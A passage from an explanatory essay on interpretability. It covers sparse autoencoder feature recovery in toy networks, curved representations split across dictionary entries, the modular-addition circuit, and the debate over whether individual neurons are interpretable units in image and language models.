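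### Toy networks with known features

Researchers can choose the features of a toy network themselves, which gives them a list of true features to check an SAE against. Nobody has such a list for a language model.

Bal built a network that had to compress 32 features into eight dimensions. Each feature was absent 95% of the time, and some mattered more to the training loss than others. The network dropped the ten least important features and represented the other 22 well. Bal then trained 128-entry SAEs on the network's activations and counted a true feature as recovered if its absolute cosine similarity with some dictionary direction was at least 0.90.

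The results depended heavily on how many entries could be active at once:

| Active entries allowed | Reconstruction error | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| 13 | 0.0003 | 11% |

The SAE that reconstructed activations best was the worst at finding the true features. An activation in this network has only eight numbers, so 13 entries can reconstruct it closely even if they point in the wrong directions. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a similar result from another artificial setting with 128 true features, where allowing 50 active entries instead of 20 reduced recovery from 98.4% to 23.4%.

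For each of the 22 features, Bal also gave the network inputs with only that feature present and checked whether the entry with the matching direction became active. In the SAE with four active entries, two of the 22 matching entries (9%) never became active, although their directions matched the features almost perfectly. Switching off an entry that is already inactive changes nothing, so Bal calls these matches causally inert.

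In the SAE with 13 active entries, 17 of the 22 nearest matches (77%) were inert. Only one of the 17 had passed the 0.90 standard, although Bal's abstract describes them as having passed it. The others were poor matches, so it is less surprising that they were inert. When Bal repeated the experiment with new training runs, 18 features passed the standard in this SAE, and three of them (17%) were inert. The four-entry SAE again had two inert matches out of 22.

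The near-perfect matches failed because of superposition. The network had stored two features on one line, pointing in opposite directions, as in $h = f_1 - f_2$, the smallest example of superposition. The SAE learned one entry for that line. The entry was active for the first feature but never for the second, because its strength couldn't be negative. Since the matching rule ignored the sign, the entry counted as recovering both features.

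The entry could still be used to steer the second feature, even though it would be useless for monitoring it. When Bal set the entry to a negative strength, the output for the second feature rose by 310 times the average change in the other outputs. Absorption causes the reverse problem, where the general entry's direction may be right but the entry misses some of its cases.

A matching rule that accounted for sign would have caught these cases, so they are partly due to a flaw in how Bal scored the matches. But rules like Bal's are common, and comparing dictionary directions under any rule tests only what an entry adds to the reconstruction. It does not test when the entry is active, which the encoder determines.

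Bal ran the same audit on a published SAE for GPT-2, using 83 concepts. There were no true features to compare with, so Bal estimated a direction for each concept from sample prompts and lowered the standard to 0.5. Seven concepts passed, and one of those matches was inert, but seven is too few to estimate a rate. One entry was the nearest match for eight different concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, which suggests that some of the matches meant very little.

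These experiments help the realist by showing that an SAE can find real features when they exist. But Bal could tell that four was the right number of active entries only by knowing the answer in advance. A sceptic can also reply that Bal built the toy data from separate features, while the dispute is about whether a language model's activations are built that way.

### Curves that straight lines divide

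Some structures in a network may be real without being single directions. Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained SAEs on artificial data that included spheres, doughnut shapes and Möbius strips in *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* The SAEs captured these shapes in three ways, depending on how many entries they used for each point.

A circle with the 12 months spaced evenly around it illustrates them:

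- **Shattering:** the SAE has a separate entry for each month, and only one is active at a time.
- **Compact capture:** the SAE has four entries, pointing up, down, left and right, and combines them to reach any month. A month at 30 degrees has a strength of 0.87 on "right" and 0.5 on "up".
- **Dilution:** several entries each cover a few neighbouring months, and their ranges overlap.

With shattering, someone would see 12 clear features and might never notice the circle. With compact capture, the four entries would be hard to label, because none of them stands for a month.

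Goodfire found dilution in real networks. One curve represented temperature, with a feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" at one end and a feature about extreme heat at the other. Both labels may be accurate, but a list of them leaves out that the network represents temperatures in order. Goodfire's researchers found curves like this in Llama 3.1 8B by grouping features by their activation patterns.

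This may be one reason features change with the seed. There are many ways to divide a curve among straight lines, and two SAEs can learn different ones. On that view, the curve is real, but the individual entries depend on the method. A defender of directions can reply that the entries were good enough to lead researchers to the curve, but that makes them a way to find the structure rather than the structure itself.

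There is also evidence that a direction in a network doesn't always have one meaning. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that made a language model do four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was applied. If a direction always stood for one concept, applying the vector more strongly should have produced more of that concept. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steered the model towards their own task but, when added together, steered it towards an unrelated one.

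Hewitt trained the vectors to have these effects, so they may not resemble anything the model does by itself. The result refutes the claim that every direction must have one meaning, but leaves open whether each direction a network normally uses has only one. It also makes odd steering results easier to understand, such as the feature that produced coffee at one strength and hot tea at a higher one.

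### A network that adds around a circle

Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out in detail how a small network computes its answers. The network was trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, such as 113. With 113, sums wrap around like hours on a clock, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The computation they found wasn't a list of features like "Texas" or "coffee".

The network turns each number into an angle. For inputs $a$ and $b$, it represents the sines and cosines of $\omega a$ and $\omega b$, where $\omega$ is $2\pi/113$ times a whole number. It then combines them using

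$$\cos\omega(a+b) = \cos\omega a\,\cos\omega b - \sin\omega a\,\sin\omega b,$$

along with a similar rule for the sine. Finally, it gives each possible answer $c$ a score of

$$\cos\omega(a+b-c).$$

For 100 + 20, the answer 7 gives $a+b-c = 113$, which is a whole number of turns, so the score is 1. Nearby answers can also score close to 1, but the network adds the scores from several values of $\omega$, and only the right answer scores high on all of them.

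The formula requires multiplication, which the network's MLP has no simple way to do. At first, researchers confirmed by checking every possible input that the MLP's output matched the products, without knowing how it produced them. One later suggestion was that it approximated squares with straight-line segments, since

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2}{4}.$$

A further analysis, *Modular Addition Without Black-boxes*, found that the MLP approximates the area under a curve, with each neuron contributing one narrow strip. The total area gives the quantity the network needs.

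Each neuron has a precise role, but "the strip at this angle" isn't a property of the numbers being added, and one strip is useless without the others. The example supports realism about mechanisms, because there was a fact about how the network multiplied and researchers could discover it. It counts against the idea that every part of a computation has its own meaning. The early account also shows that a description can match every output of the MLP without explaining how the MLP computed them.

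Defenders of features can fairly say that the sines and cosines are themselves features, though unfamiliar ones, and that addition is a special case because language models deal with far more facts about the world. But language models also have to count, compare and keep track of positions, and some of that work may look more like the strips than like a Texas feature.

### Back to single neurons

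If the problem is that researchers choose the dictionary, they could study neurons instead, which are already part of the network. An MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons' axes would change what the network computes. In the residual stream, however, someone could rotate the axes and adjust the surrounding weights to keep the outputs essentially the same. This makes neurons better candidates for real units than most directions are.

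Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence that neurons mix unrelated features. A famous neuron in the image network InceptionV1 responded to both cats and cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks it was responding to a V shape they share. In another well-known case, a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons so that later layers could recover it, but Cammarata found that nothing later in the network uses that combination.

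Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with newer design improvements. With the same training data and network size, the share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The neurons in the smallest networks covered broader categories, such as all cars rather than particular kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons forces unrelated concepts to share a neuron, the smallest networks should instead have had the most mixing of this kind.

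This is a good test of one explanation for mixed neurons, but it concerns image networks, and people had to judge which neurons were interpretable. Cammarata says the 90% estimate for language models depends on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one thing. One neuron began training as a detector for the letters "iy", then detected "diy", and later "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the final examples might call the neuron mixed, but knowing its history makes it look coherent.

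What a neuron adds to the output can also be clearer than what activates it. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that promotes the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automatic label, based on when the neuron is active, doesn't mention John. The neuron looks mixed when judged by its inputs, but its effect is consistent. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to different layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network.

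They also tested whether facts are spread across too many neurons to read. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally had to do with related concepts. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

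Tigges and colleagues report that descriptions of neurons in one Qwen model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active. But the comparison was with random text, an easy test for the same reason it was with SAE labels. Their intervention is more informative. When they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert neurons to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

That model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. inneratom-ai found that in two other such models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the router had already sorted the tokens. It is still unknown whether this is also true of the Qwen model.

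Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks Cammarata's essay is little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the leading models. Labelling the parts of a network is much less than understanding it, as Hilton's objection illustrates, but neither objection shows that neurons are the wrong units.

The neuron results don't have to conflict with the case for superposition either. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, which needs more compression, but not in the neurons, where it would cause too much interference. Dictionaries might then still be useful for the residual stream, though all the problems of choosing one would remain.

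For a realist, neurons are certainly real units, but their labels may still be wrong. There may also be too many neurons to read. By inneratom-ai's count, the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons for each token to keep its predictions nearly unchanged. Explaining one behaviour may take far fewer, since *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons gave as sparse a description as SAE features and used them to trace circuits. But if people have to group neurons to understand a larger computation, they will again have to show that the groups belong to the network.
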